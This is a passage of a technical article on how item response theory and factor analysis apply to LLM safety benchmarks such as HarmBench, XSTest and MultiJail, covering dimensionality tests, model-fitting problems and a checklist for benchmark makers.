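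HarmBench's prompts varied too. The copyright prompts were much less aligned with safety than the rest, and Stewart and colleagues also found that these prompts differed from the others.

At first sight, BenchMIRT contradicts the two-ended factor. If strictness drove the responses to harmless prompts, those prompts should have fallen at the opposite end of the safety dimension from the harmful ones, and the two halves of XSTest would have largely cancelled out. But XSTest as a whole still correlated with safety at 0.53. An alignment with reasoning suggests that the more capable models were better at recognising harmless prompts, an ability closer to h than to s.

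The choice of prompts could explain much of the difference. OR-Bench-Hard contains prompts that leading models refused, so capable models do badly on it partly because of how its prompts were chosen. XSTest is much easier. Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, so most failures there probably come from weaker models or unusually strict ones.

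The results also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning tests, so their analysis had little chance of finding a reasoning factor that harmless prompts could load on. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix could produce different dimensions, and that the models it analyzed all date from March 2025 or earlier. Adding OR-Bench-Hard to the BenchMIRT suite and fitting a third dimension would test whether strictness and reasoning both affect how models respond to the same harmless prompts.

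## HarmBench: evidence that one dimension is not enough

Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single trait is enough to explain how models respond to HarmBench, which is a stricter test than asking whether one dimension dominates. The trait they proposed was harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests. They concluded that HarmBench doesn't measure this or any other single attribute. The conclusion is sound, but one badly fitted model makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and most of the effect seems to come from one unusual set of prompts.

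### Why only HarmBench was usable

The data come from version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety. Four of its five datasets contain harmful requests, so each might measure harmful refusal. Stewart and colleagues set three of these aside because of saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as a benchmark no longer reliably distinguishing between the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarises the results, reports that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues had already warned of saturation in *HELM Safety* (2024), when they launched the leaderboard.

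Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six leading models in November 2025. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench, but only from 0.92 to 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests and from 0.96 to 1.00 on Anthropic Red Team.

Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page of statistics on the same HELM data, nevertheless marks HarmBench as saturated too. Both descriptions can be right, because Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 19 of 77 models scored at least 0.95 on HarmBench. The benchmark therefore distinguishes poorly among the safest models but still separates them from the rest. A dimensionality test can use the variation across all the models, but its result will mostly describe how the less safe ones differ.

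HELM sends each HarmBench prompt directly to the model, without the jailbreak techniques the benchmark's designers used. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, then grade each answer on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if both gave it the top grade. That left 398 prompts with usable variation, answered by 81 models.

The designers had sorted these prompts by type of request and by harm domain. The types are standard (199 direct harmful requests), contextual (99 requests that come with a longer scenario) and copyright (100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text). The domains are copyright (100 prompts), cybercrime (67), misinformation (65), illegal activities (63), chemical or biological harm (56), harassment (25) and general harm (22).

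### Eigenvalues against random responses

The first test was the version of parallel analysis described earlier, which used random zeros and ones matched to each prompt's pass rate. Several eigenvalues after the first exceeded the random cut-off. Stewart and colleagues argue that with one factor plus noise, only the first eigenvalue should exceed it.

That argument does not account for difficulty factors, which can appear even when the items measure a single trait. O'Connor advises against a closely related method, which shuffles the real responses so that each item keeps its distribution, because factors that reflect similar distributions can still emerge. *Three approaches to determining the dimensionality of binary items* (Roznowski, Tucker and Humphreys, 1991) found that none of the eigenvalue indices it tested was accurate enough except under the most favourable conditions.

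Related models could add further eigenvalues. The pool includes at least five pairs of nearly identical models, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking, or an IBM Granite model with and without an added safety filter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a similar test on their eight benchmarks and got an upper bound of 22 dimensions, which they attributed to having far fewer models than items. Stewart and colleagues use their own eigenvalue result only as a screen and rely on the two tests that follow.

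### Exploratory and confirmatory models

Both of the other tests use MIRT, with the following equation:

P(safe) = σ(Σₖ aᵢₖ(θₘₖ − bᵢₖ))

Here θₘₖ is model m's level on trait k, and aᵢₖ is the discrimination of prompt i on that trait. In an exploratory model, every prompt can depend on every trait, and the analyst chooses only the number of traits. In a confirmatory model, the analyst also decides in advance which trait each prompt depends on and sets its discriminations on the other traits to zero. Stewart and colleagues fitted exploratory models with one to ten traits and two confirmatory models, one with a trait for each of the three request types and one with a trait for each of the seven harm domains.

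To compare the models, they hid a random 20% of the responses, fitted each model to the rest, and scored its predictions of the hidden responses by log-loss. They repeated this with five different random splits. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the response that actually occurred, so lower is better. Giving every response a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and giving every response a 67% probability of being safe, which is the overall safe rate, would score 0.63.

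The table also includes the 1PL, another name for the Rasch model, and the 3PL. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives the 3PL as

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

where c is the chance of success for a test-taker with very low θ. On an exam, c represents guessing. The last column is a new calculation from the AIC values that Stewart and colleagues report, and gives the log-loss on the responses used for fitting.

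| Model | Traits | Held-out log-loss | Log-loss in fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| One trait, 1PL | 1 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| One trait, 3PL | 1 | 0.322 | 0.292 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 | 0.287 | 0.244 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 3 | 0.284 | 0.243 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 10 | 0.284 | 0.247 |
| Request types, 1PL | 3 | 0.263 | 0.244 |
| Request types, 2PL | 3 | 0.258 | 0.225 |
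| Harm domains, 2PL | 7 | 0.255 | 0.218 |

Every model with several traits outperforms every model with one. The exploratory models improve sharply at two traits and then stay at about 0.28, so they don't identify a particular number of traits. The seven harm domains predict slightly better than the three request types, but Stewart and colleagues prefer the three types because that model is simpler and has a lower AIC and BIC. They regard the rejection of a single dimension as the firm result and don't claim to know the true number.

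### Why 0.470 is a poor baseline

Much of the drop from 0.470 to 0.258, the most striking comparison in the table, probably arose because the 2PL was estimated badly. The 1PL is a 2PL with all the discriminations equal, so the best-fitting 2PL must fit the training responses at least as well as the 1PL does. The estimated 2PL fits them far worse, at 0.466 against 0.314. Overfitting can't explain this, since an overfitted model does well on the training responses and badly only on new ones.

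Stewart and colleagues used the software package py-irt, which estimates the parameters by variational inference, an approximate method. Its priors could make the fit to the training data slightly worse, but a gap this large suggests that the estimates are inaccurate. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, compared py-irt with several alternatives on simulated data. They found it substantially less accurate, particularly for discriminations, so they left it out of their analyses of real benchmarks. Their simulations used at least 200 models, so they don't show exactly how py-irt behaves with 81.

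Other HarmBench data also point to a fitting problem. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 1PL and 2PL to their own HarmBench responses with different software, the 2PL's AIC was better by 615, whereas in Stewart and colleagues' analysis it was worse by 8,648. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a similar failure with the more complex 4PL, which fitted several benchmarks worse than the 3PL, a special case of it. They attributed this to failed optimisation.

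The exploratory models seem to have the same problem. A model with three unrestricted traits can reproduce anything that the request-type model can, yet it fits the training responses worse (0.243 against 0.225). The ten-trait model also fits worse than the two-trait model. The plateau at 0.28 may therefore reflect the limits of the software rather than the number of traits in the data.

Stewart and colleagues do not rely on 0.470 in their main comparison, which is between the 3PL and the three request types. The request types do better in all five splits, by an average of 0.064. Results barely varied across 20 random starting points per split, but this doesn't rule out an estimation problem, because every start can end at the same poor solution.

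The two 1PL models give a cleaner comparison because neither has to estimate discriminations. Going from one trait to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263, so the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the actual response rises from 72% to 77%. This reduction in log-loss is substantial, about a third of the one from 0.470 to 0.258. However, a single-trait model with properly estimated discriminations might close part of the gap, for example by giving low discriminations to prompts that have little to do with the main trait.

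### How much depends on copyright

The three estimated traits are correlated, but copyright is less closely related to the other two than they are to each other. For each correlation, the table shows how often, for two models picked at random, the safer one on the first trait would be the less safe one on the second. These figures are a new calculation that assumes the traits are normally distributed.

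| Pair of request types | Correlation | Models swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and contextual | 0.785 | 21% |
| Contextual and copyright | 0.603 | 29% |
| Standard and copyright | 0.451 | 35% |

Stewart and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends mostly on whether it learned the text in training, while its response to a weapons request depends more on whether it refuses. Results in *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, support this. Larger models were generally no easier to attack than smaller ones, but the largest produced copyrighted text more often. The paper suggests that smaller models could not recall it.

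A weak model can thus pass a copyright prompt without refusing. This might also explain why the 3PL outperforms the other one-trait models here, since its parameter c gives even models with very low θ some chance of a safe response. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient judging of some prompts could also produce this minimum chance.

Memorisation is a less certain explanation of HELM's data than of the original benchmark's. HarmBench's designers checked copyright answers with a program that looked for the protected text. HELM's judges grade answers for harmfulness, and may give a lower score to a model that attempts the task but gets the words wrong. If so, the copyright trait would reflect a model's willingness to reproduce text as well as its ability to do so.

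To test whether the copyright prompts alone were responsible, Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared one trait with two on the standard and contextual requests. Average log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with two, and it was lower with two in every split. This is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual response from 74.6% to 75.7%, a much smaller gain than on the full benchmark.

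This is the best evidence against the view that HarmBench measures refusal plus a copyright oddity, but it isn't conclusive. Both IRT models are 2PLs fitted with py-irt, and there is no 1PL or 3PL result for this subset to check whether the one-trait 2PL was estimated properly this time. The five splits also reuse the same 81 language models, so their agreement shows that the gain doesn't depend on which responses were hidden, but not that it would recur with other language models. Refitting with one developer's models left out at a time would be a better check. Stewart and colleagues say the gain supports some remaining structure but doesn't establish two distinct constructs.

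A second trait for contextual requests might reflect comprehension or grading rather than refusal. A scenario gives the model more text to understand, and a weak model may miss what makes the request harmful. A strict judge may also find more to object to in a partial answer to a detailed request.

### Comparing models from different developers

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when test-takers from two groups have the same θ but different chances of passing an item. If the responses depend only on harmful refusal, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same θ should be equally likely to refuse any given prompt. The comparison is only between models with similar θ, so a difference in the two developers' average safety is not DIF.

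Their main method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, sorts the models into three bands by θ and compares the groups within each band. The invented results below are for one prompt and two developers, P (21 models) and Q (11 models).

| Band (invented) | P safe | P unsafe | Q safe | Q unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low θ | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle θ | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| High θ | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

For each band, multiply P's safe responses by Q's unsafe ones and divide by the number of models in the band. Add up the results, then divide by the same sum with safe and unsafe exchanged:

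(3×1/10 + 4×1/11 + 6×0/11) / (4×2/10 + 3×3/11 + 1×4/11) = 0.66/1.98 = 0.33

The odds of a safe response from a P model are a third of those from a Q model with similar θ. With so few models, an odds ratio this extreme could easily arise by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a prompt only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those 5,000 ratios.

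In a comparison of 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, the test flagged 13 prompts when a single θ covered the whole benchmark, but only one when each request type had its own θ. A second method, based on logistic regression, reduced its flags from 17 to two with the same change. With a separate θ for each harm domain, a few flags remained, mainly for cybercrime. The same tests flagged no prompts when comparing closed models with open-weight models, even though their average pass rates were 0.78 and 0.51.

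Several traits would produce the fall from 13 flags to one. For example, if Anthropic's models were better on copyright and OpenAI's on standard requests, a single θ would average over the difference, which would then show up as DIF on particular prompts. But Stewart and colleagues caution that the fall has other possible causes. Each θ for a request type comes from the same prompts that the test then examines, so it can absorb a real difference between the developers. Models from one developer are also closely related, which may have inflated the original count of 13. The single θ could also be unreliable if it came from the 2PL that fitted so badly.

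The fall is also less complete under a looser criterion. With a separate 5% cut-off for each prompt, 94 of the 398 prompts exceeded their cut-off under a single θ and 50 still did under three, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Some differences between the developers therefore seem to remain within each request type, though the chance figure is too low because related models are not independent.

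### How HarmBench and MultiJail can both be right

The MultiJail study found that one dimension dominates, and the HarmBench study found that one is not enough. Both findings appear to be true of HarmBench.

The correlations among its three traits allow a rough check. Put into a matrix, they are

| | Standard | Contextual | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.785 | 0.451 |
| Contextual | 0.785 | 1 | 0.603 |
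| Copyright | 0.451 | 0.603 | 1 |

Three traits predict HarmBench responses clearly better than one, even though the eigenvalues of this matrix would have justified a single IRT model for all of HarmBench under the rule that Zhang and colleagues applied to MultiJail. Under that rule, a single model is justified if the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is above 3. The eigenvalues here are about 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19, so the ratio is 3.9. This is a new calculation, not a result from Stewart and colleagues. Weighting each request type by its number of prompts raises the ratio to about 4.4.

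The ratio of 3.9 isn't directly comparable with MultiJail's 7.37, because it comes from three estimated traits rather than observed responses and depends on correlations estimated with py-irt. Noise in the observed responses could make a ratio computed from single prompts much lower than 3.9. The calculation shows only that traits this distinct can have a ratio above 3.

As with MultiJail, good predictions from a one-trait model don't rule out several traits. Stanford AIMS fitted the 1PL to the HELM data for HarmBench and got an AUC of 0.924 on held-out responses, close to the 0.940 that the full one-trait model reached on MultiJail. Spagliardi and colleagues found that ranking models by θ from a one-trait 2PL gave almost the same order as ranking them by their plain HarmBench scores, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. That agreement supports using one trait to reproduce the overall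 ranking, but it isn't evidence about the number of traits, because θ and the plain score both summarise the same responses.

The studies also differ in ways that could make HarmBench less unidimensional than MultiJail.

| | MultiJail study | HarmBench study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Short requests, ten languages | Standard, contextual and copyright requests, English |
| Judge | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B |
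| Counted as safe | Either of the top two grades | Top grade from both judges |
| Responses per prompt | Ten | One |
| Models | 16, all closed | 81, of which 33 open-weight or similar |

The prompts are probably the most important difference. MultiJail has no copyright category, and its prompts are mostly the opening sentences of conversations, so nearly all of them resemble HarmBench's standard requests. The two distinctions that Stewart and colleagues found most useful hardly exist in MultiJail. The models also matter, because HELM's pool ranges from small open models to GPT-5.1, and with such a wide range of ability, memorisation and comprehension can affect the results more.

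HarmBench's separate request types therefore don't contradict the claim that MultiJail's harm topics share one trait. The closest evidence on topics comes from the model with seven harm domains, which predicts about as well as the model with three request types even though it ignores the difference between standard and contextual requests. Topics may therefore carry some information of their own. Correlations among the six domains other than copyright were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85. Comparing a one-trait model with a six-topic model after removing copyright would directly test whether the topics share one trait, but Stewart and colleagues report only the comparison between standard and contextual requests.

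## Tests that say how much the categories add

A benchmark maker who learns that one trait is not enough to explain the results still has to decide whether the categories differ enough to justify separate scores. This depends on the size of the category effects, which a bifactor model can estimate. Tests on simulated data and held-out models can then show how far to trust the estimate.

### The bifactor model

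In a bifactor model, every prompt loads on a general factor and on one category factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, use an IRT version to study an AI leaderboard. For a safety prompt in category k, it is

P(safe) = σ(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b)

Here θ₀ is the model's level on the general trait and θₖ is its level on the category trait. In factor-analytic terms, the correlation between two prompts is the product of their general loadings, plus the product of their category loadings if they share a category.

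The invented benchmark below has three prompts in each of three categories. The loadings describe the continuous tendencies behind the zeros and ones, and are the same for all three prompts in a category.

| Category (invented) | General loading λ₀ | Category loading λₖ | Unique variance ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Self-harm | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Weapons | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.39 |

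Explained common variance (ECV) is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain:

ECV = Σλ₀² / (Σλ₀² + Σλₖ²) = 4.14 / (4.14 + 1.47) = 0.74

Omega hierarchical (ωh) is the general factor's share of the variance in the total score. Its denominator also includes the category factors and the unique variances:

ωh = (Σλ₀)² / ((Σλ₀)² + Σₖ(Σλₖ)² + Σψ) = 36 / (36 + 4.41 + 3.39) = 0.82

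In the middle term, the analyst adds up the category loadings within each category, squares each sum, and then adds the squares.

An ωh of 0.82 means that the total score mostly reflects the general factor. For the score on the three weapons prompts, the same calculation attributes 34% of the variance to the general factor and 49% to the weapons factor. An evaluator interested in weapons would therefore miss much of the information in the weapons score by using only the total.

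Omega hierarchical also rises with the number of categories, because unrelated category factors partly cancel in a total. With 18 categories, six like each row of the table, ωh would be 0.97, even though the weapons-like categories would be just as distinct as before. ECV would still be 0.74, so it is a better guide to how much the categories add. ωh is more useful for judging what the total score measures.

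Two definitions of ECV are in use, and they can give different values. Hardy divides the first eigenvalue of the common variance by the sum of all its eigenvalues. For the invented table, this gives 0.81 and the other definition gives 0.74, because the first eigenvalue includes some of the variance from the category factors.

ωh cannot show how much the categories add if its formula leaves out the category factors. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* reports an ωh of 0.998 for 428 questions and uses this as its main evidence for a single factor. But the paper's formula contains only general loadings and unique variances, both calculated from a one-trait 2PL. With 428 questions, that formula would give 0.98 even if every loading were only 0.3. The value is high because there are many questions, and it would be high whether or not the fields had factors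 of their own.

### Why bifactor models fit so well

The general factor in a bifactor model is partly a choice about how to describe the data. O'Connor describes the Schmid-Leiman transformation, which starts with correlated category factors, extracts a general factor from their correlations, and removes its variance from the category factors. The transformation can also be reversed. Three category factors that correlate with each other at 0.89, 0.62 and 0.59 reproduce the invented table's correlations exactly, without a general factor.

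The bifactor model is also more flexible than the correlated-factor model behind that transformation. The transformation fixes the ratio of general to category loadings within each category, while a bifactor model lets every prompt have its own ratio. This extra freedom can let it fit patterns caused by paraphrased prompts, noise, or a second trait unrelated to the categories. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors and absorb local dependence in human data, but that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models.

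Shuffling the category labels is one way to measure the effect of this flexibility. Hardy and colleagues did this with Open LLM Leaderboard data covering 4,287 models and six benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics and following instructions. They repeatedly drew small samples of questions from each benchmark and fitted six structures to each sample, then shuffled which question belonged to which benchmark and fitted the structures again. The shuffled figures below come from subtracting the reported drop in CFI, on which higher values mean a better fit.

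| Structure | CFI, real labels | CFI, shuffled labels | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.760 | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Unrelated benchmark factors | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.95 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.73 |
| Second-order factor | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.94 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.77 |

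The bifactor model improved on one general factor by 0.083 with the real labels and by 0.037 with meaningless labels, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on the benchmarks. For the last structure, which had the best fit, the proportion was 87%. A better fit for a bifactor model than for one factor is therefore weak evidence for harm categories on its own.

The structures rank differently on prediction than on fit. The model with uncorrelated benchmark factors fitted the correlations very poorly but predicted held-out responses as well as the bifactor model, probably because each benchmark's factor could also capture general ability. The model with correlated factors predicted much worse, even though it includes the uncorrelated model as a special case. This could be overfitting, but unstable estimation is also possible, as it was in the HarmBench comparison.

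Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model because it balances fit, prediction and simplicity. They found that dependence between questions remained under all six structures. Their results support summarising the leaderboard with the bifactor model, but not treating its factors as a complete account of what the ranked models can do.

On this leaderboard, the general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters in a model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also analysed results from the leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Including size in the statistical model removed that factor. On a safety benchmark, differences in refusal strictness could similarly produce a general factor, so a high ECV would not establish that the benchmark measures a general skill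 at recognising harm.

### Simulating a benchmark with one trait

Shuffling the category labels tests whether the categories matter. To test for any second dimension, the analyst needs to know what results a single trait would produce in a table of the same size.

Ordinary parallel analysis compares the data with independent random responses. This is the wrong comparison, because those responses contain no trait and the analyst already has evidence of one.

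Suppose one trait drives the responses of 500 models to 100 prompts, half with a safe rate of 50% and half with a safe rate of 95%. As in the earlier difficulty-factor example, the Pearson correlation is 0.33 between two 50% prompts, 0.20 between two 95% prompts and 0.17 between one of each. The second eigenvalue would be about 4.9. Independent random responses with the same safe rates would give about 2, so parallel analysis, which compares the two values, would find a second factor that does not exist. Responses simulated from the one-trait model would give about 5, so comparing against them would correctly show no evidence of a second factor.

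The simulation follows the same steps as the parametric bootstrap for Q3, but the analyst records two other statistics, the second eigenvalue and the Q3 gap. The Q3 gap is the average Q3 for pairs of items in the same category minus the average for pairs in different categories. For each statistic, the analyst reports the real value minus the simulated average, alongside the p-value.

The two statistics can disagree. A large second eigenvalue with an ordinary Q3 gap suggests a dimension that cuts across the categories, such as sensitivity to fictional framing. A large Q3 gap with an ordinary second eigenvalue suggests category effects, or paraphrased prompts, that are too small or too scattered to produce a large eigenvalue.

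The study of Humanity's Last Exam shows why simulation can be better than subtracting a fitted correlation. Its residual correlations averaged −0.462 within fields and −0.466 between them. Both are far below zero because the study subtracted correlations meant for continuous tendencies from Pearson correlations between scores of zero or one. The paper argues that this affects both averages equally, so comparing them is still valid. Simulating zero-or-one scores would avoid the mismatch. The study also found that ability in each of the four largest fields correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87, and took this as a sign that the field scores add little. The correlations expected from a single trait depend on the number of questions and models, which a simulation takes into account.

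The simulated tables will be wrong if the software estimates the fitted model's discriminations badly, so the analyst should first check that the tables reproduce the real safe rates and first eigenvalue. The simulated rows also have to be related to each other in the same way as the real ones, including rows that come from one model run under different settings.

An ordinary result can also mean that the study was too small. To check this, the analyst can simulate data from a bifactor model with category effects just large enough to matter, and count how often the test detects them. If it detects them only 30% of the time, failing to find a second factor is weak evidence that the benchmark measures one dimension.

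### Holding out responses, models and families

Predicting hidden responses can also show how much the categories add, but the result depends on which responses the analyst hides. When Stewart and colleagues compared statistical models of HarmBench, they hid single responses and kept the rest of each language model's responses in the data, along with those of closely related language models.

Suppose five versions of one language model all fail the same 20 prompts, which other models handle safely. A second trait can represent this quirk and improve predictions of the five versions' hidden responses. Hiding one whole version doesn't prevent this, because the pattern remains in the other four. If the analyst leaves out all five, the remaining data don't contain the pattern, and the second trait no longer helps.

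| Held out | What good predictions show |
|---|---|
| Single responses | The structure can fill gaps for known models and prompts |
| Whole models | It describes new models, possibly only relatives of known ones |
| Developer families | It describes models from other developers |
| Models and prompts together | It describes new models on new prompts |

When Zhang and colleagues held out whole developers, the IRT model was at a disadvantage because it had no trait estimates for those developers' models. For a fairer test, the analyst can estimate the prompts' parameters from other developers' models, use half of a held-out model's responses in each category to estimate its traits, and predict the other half. The analyst can do this once with a single trait and once with category traits, then report the difference in log-loss.

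Hardy's *Refactor Analysis* uses a stricter design that splits both the rows and the columns of the table. To predict how one group of test-takers answers one group of items, it estimates the test-takers' loadings from their answers to the other items, and the items' loadings from the other test-takers' answers. It then multiplies the two sets of loadings to get the predicted answers. Hardy argues that this measures how well the method predicts new test-takers' answers to new items, whereas hiding single entries measures prediction for test-takers and items already seen.

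Hardy also compared 19 AI benchmarks with the 200 human-test datasets used in the main analysis. The AUC fell by 0.016 on the AI benchmarks and by 0.082 on the human tests when the task changed from reconstructing the same data to predicting held-out blocks. One dimension therefore generalised better across language models than across people. Hardy suggests that leaderboard models reflect the technology of a particular period and that the human tests were more varied. Similarity between related models could also contribute, because a random split can put them on both sides.

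Hardy's recommendation to use the quadrant correlation does not suit safety benchmarks. Hardy found that it usually reconstructed responses better than the Pearson or tetrachoric correlation. The quadrant correlation between two prompts is the share of models that give the same result on both minus the share that give different results. If two unrelated prompts each have a safe rate of 95%, their results match 90.5% of the time by chance, and their quadrant correlation is 0.81. A factor analysis of such prompts would find a very large first factor that reflected only the high safe rates. Hardy recognises that averages alone can predict many responses and includes a measure that controls for this.

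Defining a model family takes some judgement. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. In their analysis, the group that submitted a model accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores, and its architecture for 4.2%. These associations don't establish causes, but they suggest that grouping models by architecture alone would miss important similarities. Safety researchers should treat models as one family if they share either a developer or a base model.

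### A procedure for benchmark makers

The following order puts the checks that change the data before those that interpret it.

1. **Remove near-copies.** Keep one setting per model, and merge models whose responses differ no more than repeated runs of one model do. Merge paraphrased prompts as well, and give every prompt one main category. Keep a record of developers and base models for step 6.

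2. **Add harmless prompts.** Write some for each category that look dangerous but are not, without selecting them by whether current models refuse them. If the general factor raises safe responses to harmful prompts but lowers the rate of answering harmless ones, it is mostly strictness. If it raises both, it is closer to recognition.

3. **Fit the models.** Start with one trait on the harmful prompts, and check that the 2PL fits at least as well as the 1PL. Then fit a bifactor model with the real categories and with shuffled ones. Report ECV, its definition, and each category's loadings, along with the improvement that remains after shuffling.

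4. **Simulate one trait.** Generate at least 1,000 tables with the same number of models and prompts and similar safe rates. Compare the real second eigenvalue and Q3 gap with the simulated values. Use a second set of simulations, with category effects, to find the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.

5. **Report Q3 by category.** Give each category's mean and median Q3 next to the range from the one-trait simulations. With 18 categories, one will probably fall outside a 95% range by chance, so use the largest category value in each simulated table to set the cut-off.

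6. **Repeat without the most permissive family.** Remove all of its models, then repeat steps 3 to 5. Also leave out each developer in turn and compare predictions with and without category traits. A category has a good case for its own score if its effect survives these checks and is large enough to change which model an evaluator would choose.
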